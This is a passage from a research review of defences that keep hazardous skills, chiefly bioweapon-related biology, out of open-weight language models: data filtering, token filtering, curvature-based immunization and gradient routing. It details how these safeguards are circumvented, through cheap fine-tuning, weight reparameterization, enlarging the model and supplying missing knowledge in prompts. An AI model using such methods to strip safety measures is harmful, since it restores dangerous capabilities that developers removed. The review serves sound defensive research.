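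The weak filter had almost no effect on general knowledge, while the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filters' effects on general performance as minor. They plot the scores on high-school and college biology but don't list them. Because these subjects are introductory, a filter that removes papers for mentioning vaccines and immune cells could deprive a model of much of what an immunologist would want from it without changing its score on college biology.

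The unfiltered model had also acquired fairly little of the skill that the filter was meant to keep out. To save money, the researchers trained it only until it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, scores 72.4%. They did not test whether the same filter would work as well for a model that learns more from each document.

One of their checks gives some evidence that the filtered model could still learn other things. They suspected that it might do badly on WMDP simply because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, so they fine-tuned it and the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 such questions about other subjects. Both models' WMDP scores rose by only about two points, which suggests that the filtered model did lack the knowledge. The same training raised scores on an unrelated test, predicting the last word of a passage, from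 51.9% to 61.6% for the unfiltered model and from 54.1% to 61.7% for the filtered one. Filtering therefore did not seem to make the model harder to teach in general. The researchers did not test how easily it could learn harmless biology close to the removed material, which would probably be harder because the filter had taken out much of the background.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the documents their filters flagged and one without.

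At the threshold Anthropic's researchers selected, filtering lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter achieved a 42% reduction on the full set of biology questions. Anthropic's model scored so little above guessing without filtering that the whole effect is less than three percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, code and prose did not fall significantly. The results for mathematics were noisier and varied with the threshold.

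The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counts as harmful, was the best classifier in a test on AI-written documents. It scored 0.96 out of a possible 1, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running Claude on all the pretraining data would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues had it review only the documents the small model flagged. This combined filter did not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge, and the score for that knowledge rose slightly. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones in the test. They used the small classifier alone for their main result. They left the question of whether the filtering withstands fine-tuning for future work.

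### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text to remove a few unwanted sentences. It can also miss unwanted sentences in documents that are mostly about something else, and a model may learn from these. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens.

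Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain and treated biology as a closely related subject that the models should keep. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, in three steps:

1. Label some examples. The researchers used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model into features with recognisable meanings. They found about 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, to catch whole phrases.
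2. Train a small classifier to reproduce these labels, since running Gemma on all the data would be too expensive. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.
3. Train the model without the medical tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the model reads these tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also takes their place, so the model never sees them.

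Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match it. The largest model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they grow.

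The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model knew after pretraining. It does not mean that teaching it medicine afterwards would take 7,000 times as much work.

In tests based on Indian and American medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers to common health questions were also much worse, and one stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison using models with 521 million weights, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. These results are better evidence of selectivity than there is for most methods, because biology is so close to medicine. But the researchers chose where to separate the two subjects, and dangerous virology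 may be harder to separate from harmless virology.

The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few random classifier errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. This worked better in larger models, but it also lowered performance on everything else.

### Teaching the missing subject afterwards

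O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore what their filters had kept out. They trained each model on two passes through WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues count this as "tamper resistance", but say they would not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

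Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity whenever it processes text from the forget domain. Applied to the unfiltered model for comparison, it kept WMDP scores low at first, but a small amount of fine-tuning returned them to their original level. The claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant is based on earlier defences, which had generally failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

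In a second test, fine-tuning on only ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores. A model that has learned a subject and then had it suppressed may recover it after training on almost anything, while a filtered model has to learn it from relevant material. For someone without that material, this difference matters more than the number of training steps.

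The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology to the last part of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it was more likely to raise scores than lower them. They suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which improved their guesses.

Filtering's advantage over other methods seems to vary widely. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU by fine-tuning each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as much, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. The two papers used different subjects, models and measures of recovery, so their results do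 not contradict each other. But document filtering is not "ten times as resistant" in general, and researchers still disagree about why filtered models relearn slowly.

### What the resistance costs to overcome

A defence can be ten times as resistant as its predecessors and still be cheap to undo if those predecessors were very weak. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours of fine-tuning on two powerful processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four fine-tuning runs, so one run would need about ten hours on a single processor, or $50 at $5 an hour. If the 17 hours covered only one run, it would cost $170 at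 the same rate.

The longest fine-tuning run in the paper used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one afterward. A full recovery might take more training, but there is little reason to think it would be expensive. By Henderson and colleagues' standard, the filtered model therefore keeps most of its advantage over a random network, because it has already learned English and basic science.

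O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the main expense. They estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help, based on the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP. Data on truly hazardous subjects might be even harder to produce. Maiwald and colleagues note that their estimate assumes suitable data is already available, and that some people would lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

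The WMDP figure is only a loose guide to the cost of data. It includes writing thousands of test questions, which a person fine-tuning a model would not need, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database. But the researchers fine-tuned on the same collection of papers that the benchmark's questions were written from, which is better data than an outsider could expect to have. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on a dataset relates to what a model learns from it. The filter adds little more than the cost of fine-tuning if the relevant papers are public and easy to identify, but it could be a substantial barrier if the important knowledge is unpublished or scattered.

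### Information supplied in the prompt

A person may be able to get around filtering without fine-tuning the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

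Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. But fine-tuning can remove circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the abstracts alongside the questions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use supplied information could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could offer everyone the filtered model and give only trusted users, such as registered biologists, access to a database of the missing information.

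In 2025 O'Brien and his co-authors argued that this weakness added little risk, because someone who could find the right passage for the model could also read it without the model's help. O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he writes that he had paid too much attention to the chatbots of the time, and that AI agents now help him a great deal even with programming, which he already knows how to do. A model that can search for papers, read them and plan work based on them may be dangerous even if it has memorised none of them. He worries that the paper's picture of filtering was "too rosy" and that companies may treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models. The discussion below his post mentions Moonshot, a Chinese developer that has used filtering to limit a model's hacking ability.

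### Why filtering may suit facts better than tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. Two other research groups trained models on data with toxic or harmful text removed, then gave them ordinary safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

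O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on two of these models, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered one was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of harmful answers.

One proposed explanation is that the result depends on what the filter is meant to block. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot easily make up for them. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance requires no precise information, so a model that already knows the words can be rude as soon as someone tells it to insult the reader. This fits the finding that training 13 numbers can change how a model approaches mathematics.

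The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The biology and toxicity experiments used models of different sizes, trained on different data and tested in different ways. A fairer test would filter one subject and one tendency out of the same training data and compare how quickly each came back.

Rathi and Radford's work on refusal gives some support to the idea that a model has to understand a subject to respond to it safely. If the idea is right, removing medicine from the training data should make it harder to teach a model to decline medical questions. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But the model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no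 notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easy because medical words look unfamiliar to the model. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so a model trained without it would not have this signal.

The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as unfiltered ones could, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both subjects from the training data would have trouble teaching the model to refuse questions about one and respond differently to questions about the other.

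Skills fall somewhere between facts and tendencies, and these experiments provide less evidence about them. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text about a subject, but some text that makes a model more capable in that subject may not mention it. They also suggest that larger models might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples a filter misses. A reader commenting on O'Brien's page makes the related objection that a model with good general science and strong reasoning might work out the missing knowledge itself. The *Deep Ignorance* tests could not settle this because they used small models and short questions that mostly test recall.

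## Whether slow relearning can be guaranteed

Tests of a defence show how long a model resisted the fine-tuning methods that were tried, but another method may be faster, as Qi and colleagues' work on TAR showed. A mathematical proof could guarantee slow relearning for every method in a class, including untested ones. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), no defence had such a proof in early 2026.

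### The definition of a guarantee

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out what such a proof would have to establish. Let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of training steps that a fine-tuning method $A$ needs to bring the loss on the blocked skill down to a chosen level, starting from the published weights $\theta$. In simplified notation, a guarantee is a number $N$ for which the developer can prove that

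$$N \le \min_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of methods the guarantee covers. Suppose it contains three methods, which take 5,000, 800 and 12 steps to reteach the skill (invented figures). The developer can then guarantee only that relearning takes at least 12 steps, however well the model resists the slower methods.

$N$ is a lower bound on the time to relearn. Many results in the theory of training are upper bounds, which show that a method will succeed within some number of steps. These don't help a defender, because the method may succeed much sooner.

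A guarantee also needs a condition on performance on harmless tasks. Rosati and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on how much of this performance can be lost, in both the published model and the model an attacker ends up with. They set no condition on how well the model can still learn other skills, which a selective block would need. They also count only training steps, so a guarantee about total effort would have to include any work someone does on the weights before training.

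### Why missing information is not enough

Rosati and colleagues show that proving a model contains no information about a skill does not, by itself, prove that relearning the skill will be slow. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and sets one of a model's weights to a positive number for heads and a negative number for tails. Anyone who sees the weight then knows how the coin fell, so the weight and the toss share one bit of mutual information. If the weight is set to zero either way, they share none.

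Filtering removes information about particular harmful documents from the weights, while unlearning tries to remove information about the right answers from the model's internal activity. If unlearning succeeds completely, nobody can use that activity to predict the answers better than they could from how common each answer is.

Neither kind of information determines how fast a model learns, because models with different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. In one of the paper's examples, a model multiplies its input $x$ by two weights, $a$ and $b$, giving the output $abx$. The input is always 1 or −1, and the blocked skill is returning it unchanged.

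The output is always 0 if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and also if both weights are 0. The two models therefore behave identically, and their outputs contain no information about the right answer. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. When $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, a single training step with a learning rate of 1 raises $a$ to 1, and the model has the skill. When both weights are 0, both gradients are 0, so gradient descent never changes either weight.

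A guarantee based only on information must assign these two models the same $N$, so it can guarantee at most one step. That is worthless, since any model that lacks a skill needs at least one step to learn it. Complete filtering does not solve the problem, because Rosati and colleagues also describe a model that trains only on benign data, keeps its benign ability unchanged, and still learns the blocked skill in one step.

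These examples are artificial, because the right answer is already in the input and the model only has to pass it on. Large pretrained models may be similar for many skills, though, if they already have the necessary features and fine-tuning only has to connect them. The result also does not rule out guarantees that add assumptions about how training proceeds. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow relearning in practice.

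They saw the same effect in a real but very small network. They taught BERT-tiny to sort news articles into four topics, then used unlearning to suppress two of them. The model relearned those two in 280 steps. When they represented the same function with different weights, it needed only 25 steps. This comparison comes from a single run. A randomly initialised network had not reached the same standard after 1,000 steps.

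### How the order of training changes relearning time

Relearning time can also change while the information in the weights stays the same. Rosati and colleagues prove this for a model with one weight, which is also its prediction. The weight starts at 0. Training uses one harmful example, whose label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and benign examples, whose label is always 0. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

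For example, a model might train for ten steps, nine on benign examples and one on a harmful example whose label is 1. With a step size of 0.9, each step moves the weight nine-tenths of the way to the current label. If the harmful example comes last, the weight stays at 0 for nine steps and then jumps to 0.9, so the loss on the harmful example is ½ × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.005. If the harmful example comes first, the weight jumps to 0.9 immediately, and each of the nine benign steps then divides it by ten. The weight ends at 0.0000000009, and the loss on the harmful example is almost exactly 0.5.

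Now someone retrains the model on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, which multiplies the loss by 0.9² = 0.81. The number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.001 is the smallest $s$ for which

$$0.81^{s} \times L_0 \le 0.001$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before relearning. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a model that never saw the harmful example.

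| Position of the harmful example | Weight after training | Information about the label | Loss before relearning | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.005 | 8 |
| First | 0.0000000009 | 1 bit | almost 0.5 | 30 |
| Left out | 0 | none | 0.5 | 30 |

The weight holds the same information whether the harmful example came first or last, because the label can be read from the weight's sign in both cases. Yet relearning takes almost four times as long if the example came first. Leaving the example out removes the remaining bit of information but doesn't increase the number of steps needed to relearn.

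The equality holds only if the computer stores the weight precisely enough, because rounding the tiny value to zero would destroy the information. The whole difference in relearning time comes from the starting loss, unlike in the example with two weights, where the starting losses were equal.

Rosati and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They placed a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a longer run of ordinary training. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task. Relearning time fell sharply for sorting news articles when the block came near the end, but the effect was smaller for a text-writing task. In these tests, they did not measure how much information the weights held.

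### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues then turned to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering had appeared to slow the relearning of biology. They changed the weights of the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one without changing the function each model computed, then fine-tuned each version on WMDP's biology questions. Each run lasted 293 updates, and they repeated it three times with the questions in a different order. They held out 100 questions for testing.

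| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on test questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

With the original weights, the filtered model finished 14.7 points behind the unfiltered one on the test questions. The filtered model's faster form finished only 6.0 points behind. The unfiltered model's slower form finished 2.6 points below the original filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had trained on all the biology that the filter removed.

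Rosati and colleagues describe the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* as "simply artifacts of the parameterization", that is, of the particular weights used to represent a function. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they never tested the unfiltered model in a form that learns faster. A guarantee depends on the fastest method available, so a fair comparison would need the fastest-learning form of both models, and the unfiltered model might then again learn faster than the filtered one.

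The test also had only 100 questions, so chance alone gives each score a margin of about five points, which is more than the 2.6-point reversal. The models trained on multiple-choice questions of the same kind as the test, so some of the improvement may come from patterns such as the length of the right answer. The challenge did not repeat the experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained on biology papers for 10,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget".

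The gap in relearning speed between a filtered and an unfiltered model can depend heavily on which weights represent them. Anyone who has the weights can change that representation without any extra data, so a gap measured with one set of weights doesn't guarantee that relearning will stay slow.

An earlier experiment by the same group is more favourable to filtering. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned ten defended models on WMDP biology at several learning rates and counted the steps each needed to exceed 60%. At its fastest, the filtered model took about 126 steps, while the other nine, which included TAR and RepNoise, took between 20 and 66. Those nine were built from a Llama model and the filtered model was a different, weaker one, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

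Casper and colleagues' review has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*. The challenge cites that review, so the review predates the challenge and contains no reply to it.

### Condition numbers and selective slowness

Controlling the training process might also guarantee slow relearning. Most attempts alter the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, a large step overshoots and training diverges. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate, which makes progress in the flattest direction very slow. The condition number, $\kappa$, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, $\kappa$ is 100. A learning rate of 0.01 suits the sharp direction but closes only 1% of the remaining distance per step in the flat one.

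Zheng and colleagues used the condition number to define an immunized model. They consider someone who keeps the published model's features fixed and trains only a simple linear layer on top of them. A model is immunized if:

- the harmful task has a much larger condition number with the model's features than with the raw data;
- the benign task has a condition number no larger than with the raw data;
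- the model still does the benign task about as well as before.

This definition is selective because it requires the benign task to stay easy to learn. The raw data serve the same purpose as the random network in Henderson and colleagues' tests.

The theory also shows when selectivity is impossible. The condition number for each task depends on the directions in which its data vary most and least. If two tasks have exactly the same directions in the same order, no choice of linear features can make one task hard to learn and the other easy. A dangerous skill and the benign skills closest to it may well have similar data, so this is the problem with adjacent domains in mathematical form.

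In an experiment, Zheng and colleagues treated predicting a house's sale price as the harmful task and predicting its lot size as the benign one. Their method raised the condition number about 19-fold for sale price and cut it to about a twentieth for lot size. By their measure, it also succeeded for all 90 ordered pairs of handwritten-digit recognition tasks.

Their proofs cover only linear features, but they also tried the method on two deep image networks. They made it harder to teach both networks to recognise car models. One network's accuracy on its original images fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the other's rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. The benign task was the one the networks had already trained on, so the experiment does not show how easily they could learn a new one.

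The link between condition number and learning speed comes from a standard result:

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t} \, \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ is the best possible weights. With a condition number of 10, 44 steps are enough to cut the squared distance between them to 1% of its starting value. With a condition number of 1,000, about 4,600 steps are enough. But these are upper bounds. If all the remaining error lies in the sharpest direction, training can finish almost immediately, whatever the condition number.

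### From an upper bound to a lower one

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this objection and derives lower bounds instead. For small learning rates, the bound has the form

$$L(\theta_t) - L^* \ge \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t} \big(L(\theta_0) - L^*\big) - R_t$$

$L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $R_t$ grows with the squared size of the gradients during training. If those gradients are large, the right-hand side becomes negative and the bound holds trivially, because the left-hand side is never negative. A defence therefore needs both a large condition number and a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is almost flat.

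This is the right kind of bound, but its assumptions are strong. The loss must curve upwards in every direction, which is not true of a large neural network. Training must use plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at a fixed learning rate. $R_t$ also depends on gradients at later steps, which the developer cannot control after publishing the weights. The theorem therefore explains why a plateau should help, but it does not give a number of training steps that a real language model is certain to withstand.

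The paper's method, BECON, is designed to raise the condition number and create a plateau around the published weights. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, 23.9% of an undefended model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful after fine-tuning. Raising the condition number alone cut this to 20.1%, creating a plateau alone cut it to 10.4%, and doing both cut it to 3.7%.

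Fine-tuning Llama 2 on only harmful data eventually overcame BECON. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% after 5 passes through the data to 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. TAR and RepNoise ended at similar levels, 54.9% and 55.8%, though RepNoise did better than BECON after 20 and 50 passes. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

BECON is somewhat selective in practice, though the theorem covers only the harmful loss, not benign learning. After benign fine-tuning, the protected model scored 93.5% on judging the sentiment of sentences, compared with 93.9% for the unprotected model. It scored 88.5% compared with 84.1% on sorting news, and 16.0% compared with 18.2% on mathematical word problems. None of these tasks is close to the harmful one. In a separate test of biology knowledge, 60 relearning examples brought an ordinary unlearned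 model back to 63% on WMDP, but a BECON version only to 36%. That test did not measure whether the model could still learn benign biology.

### Slowing down every skill at once

SpecDef, the curvature method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, affects the learning of all skills alike. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how a network's parts fit together, some changes to its weights can raise its largest curvature as far as the developer likes without altering its outputs. Any learning rate low enough to keep training stable is then too low to have a useful effect. The formulas for training speed behind this argument are again upper bounds, so the case for SpecDef also depends on experiments.

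In those experiments, strong SpecDef settings made fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model diverge at every learning rate tested. Changing the optimizer did not get around the defence, and general benchmark scores moved by no more than one point. But according to the paper, SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions", which includes data for skills the model should still be able to learn.

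The same paper also proves that someone who understands the defence can restore normal training by enlarging the model, with the required computation growing only in proportion to the model's size. In a test on a small language model, undoing the strongest setting took about ten times as many parameters, but lengthened each training step only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Under standard assumptions, the same limit applies to any method that slows training by raising curvature in this way. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safety training, but not for stopping determined attackers.

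They suggest that later work could build on Zheng and colleagues' analysis to tie the slowdown to particular kinds of data. The group followed up in July 2026 with a paper on curvature control for specific data distributions. Rosati and colleagues cite it for guarantees that depend on stated assumptions about the attack. Such a guarantee could be selective, but it would not cover attacks that fall outside those assumptions.

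## Confining a skill to one part of the network

Filtering keeps a skill out of a model only if the developer finds the documents that teach it. Another group of methods lets the model train on those documents but directs what it learns from them into a small, reserved set of weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero and releases the rest. How well this works depends on how far the network can separate one subject from related ones, so researchers can also use these methods to vary the entanglement between subjects and study its effects.

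### Gradient routing

In the first half of each training step, the forward pass, the network processes an example and makes a prediction. In the second half, the backward pass, the training program calculates the gradients and uses them to update the weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients during the backward pass by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on the example's label. Parts of the network where the mask is 1 learn from the example as usual, and parts where it is 0 learn nothing from it, so the developer can choose which parts learn from which examples.

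In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", in a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the model had to predict that word, the mask limited learning in most layers to the weights that feed one particular entry in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which nobody had routed. They call this absorption, because related knowledge that has no label also ends up in the reserved place.

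One method for removing knowledge adds extra neurons to the network, routes the labelled examples to them during training and then deletes those neurons. A little further training on harmless text repairs some of the damage from the deletion. An experiment tested this on a small model of children's stories, with the aim of removing what it knew about stories involving trees and forests. When some of those stories had no label, the method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the stories. However, the model performed worse on all the other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of text routed. When every tree or forest story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best.

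A larger test used a model with 700 million weights and routed only 20 words and word fragments common in virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and 1.69 on virology. A short repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents removed most of this rise, leaving the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the reserved neurons had absorbed more than those words.

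Most work on routing concerns knowledge, but Cloud and colleagues also routed a behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to walk to either of two kinds of square on a small grid, and sent the learning from each kind to its own module. Labels showing which kind the agent had reached were available in only some episodes. With labels for 5% of squares, the module for the wanted behaviour did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. The two behaviours were simple and distinct, so this is only a first indication that routing can separate skills.

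### Why unlabelled examples go to the reserved part

Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering, since a developer with perfect labels could leave the unwanted documents out. Cloud and colleagues explain it in three steps. The labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part. Those features then help the model predict related, unlabelled text. Because the model makes smaller errors on that text, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features. Security vectors rely on the same effect.

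The explanation requires the reserved part to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. This is consistent with results from DEMix, an older method that sends each domain's text through a separate module. Unlabelled examples never reach the forget domain's module, so it cannot learn from them. In the tests on children's stories, deleting that module removed the model's ability in the forget domain only when every story had a label.

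### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version of the method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The original version blocked the error signal at certain neurons, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers and still let some shared weights learn from the forget domain. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the weights it wants to protect. It treats three groups of examples differently:

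| Training example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | Normal | Discard the gradients of the other weights | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as retain domain | Set the reserved weights to zero | Normal | Other weights only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All weights |

In the second row, the network trains on harmless text without the reserved weights. This prepares it for the deletion, because the rest of the network learns not to depend on those weights. The third row makes absorption possible.

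The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, and Spanish was the skill to be removed. The model had 64 million weights. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved for Spanish one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that fails to detect them.

To measure how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the network, they asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to read to know as much:

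$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The ratio of these two numbers, called the leakage, was about 0.007. For filtering, the leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage stayed below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

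With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish at least as well as SGTM and harmed English less. SGTM's advantage appeared once the classifier missed some Spanish, and was greatest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of it. Even with only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering, but its English was only as good as the filtered model's 80% of the way through training.

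The case for SGTM depends on how many documents a real filter misses. The keyword list from *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but it also flagged a great many harmless ones. A developer willing to lose that harmless text has less need for absorption. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

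A second experiment used a harder pair of subjects and a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology, 3.7% of the text, as the forget domain. Wikipedia's automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a good deal of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

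The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. The aim is a high figure for biology and a low one for everything else.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and earth science (%) | General subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The figures are negative because the filtered models trained for just as long, so they trained on more text about general subjects. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the adjacent domain than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues also found that, at any given level of performance on the adjacent domain, SGTM's model performed worse on biology than either filtered model.

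By this measure, the weakly filtered model knew as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the computation, compared with 1% for SGTM's model. A developer who cares about medicine might still choose the weak filter, because SGTM's model lost far more of its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a model that doesn't know biology should be worse at medicine, but nobody has worked out how much of it is. The earlier version of gradient routing was much less efficient. Its finished model was about as good as a weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

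To test how easily someone could restore the models' knowledge of biology, the researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. They used RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, as a comparison.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
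| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

SGTM resisted relearning seven times as long as RMU and about as long as filtering. The ordinary model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology in pretraining (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and SGTM's model needed two-thirds as many to catch up. By that measure, the deletion left little biology knowledge behind. Including the non-biology half of the retraining data, recovery used about 5% as many tokens as pretraining. That percentage would probably be smaller for a subject that made up much less of the training data, as most dangerous subjects do.

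SGTM's model was slightly worse at general subjects than the filtered models, which might have made it slower to learn anything. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched that of SGTM's model. In this comparison, SGTM's model took about as long to learn biology as the weakly filtered model. It improved faster at first, which suggests that the method had removed some of its biology knowledge only superficially.

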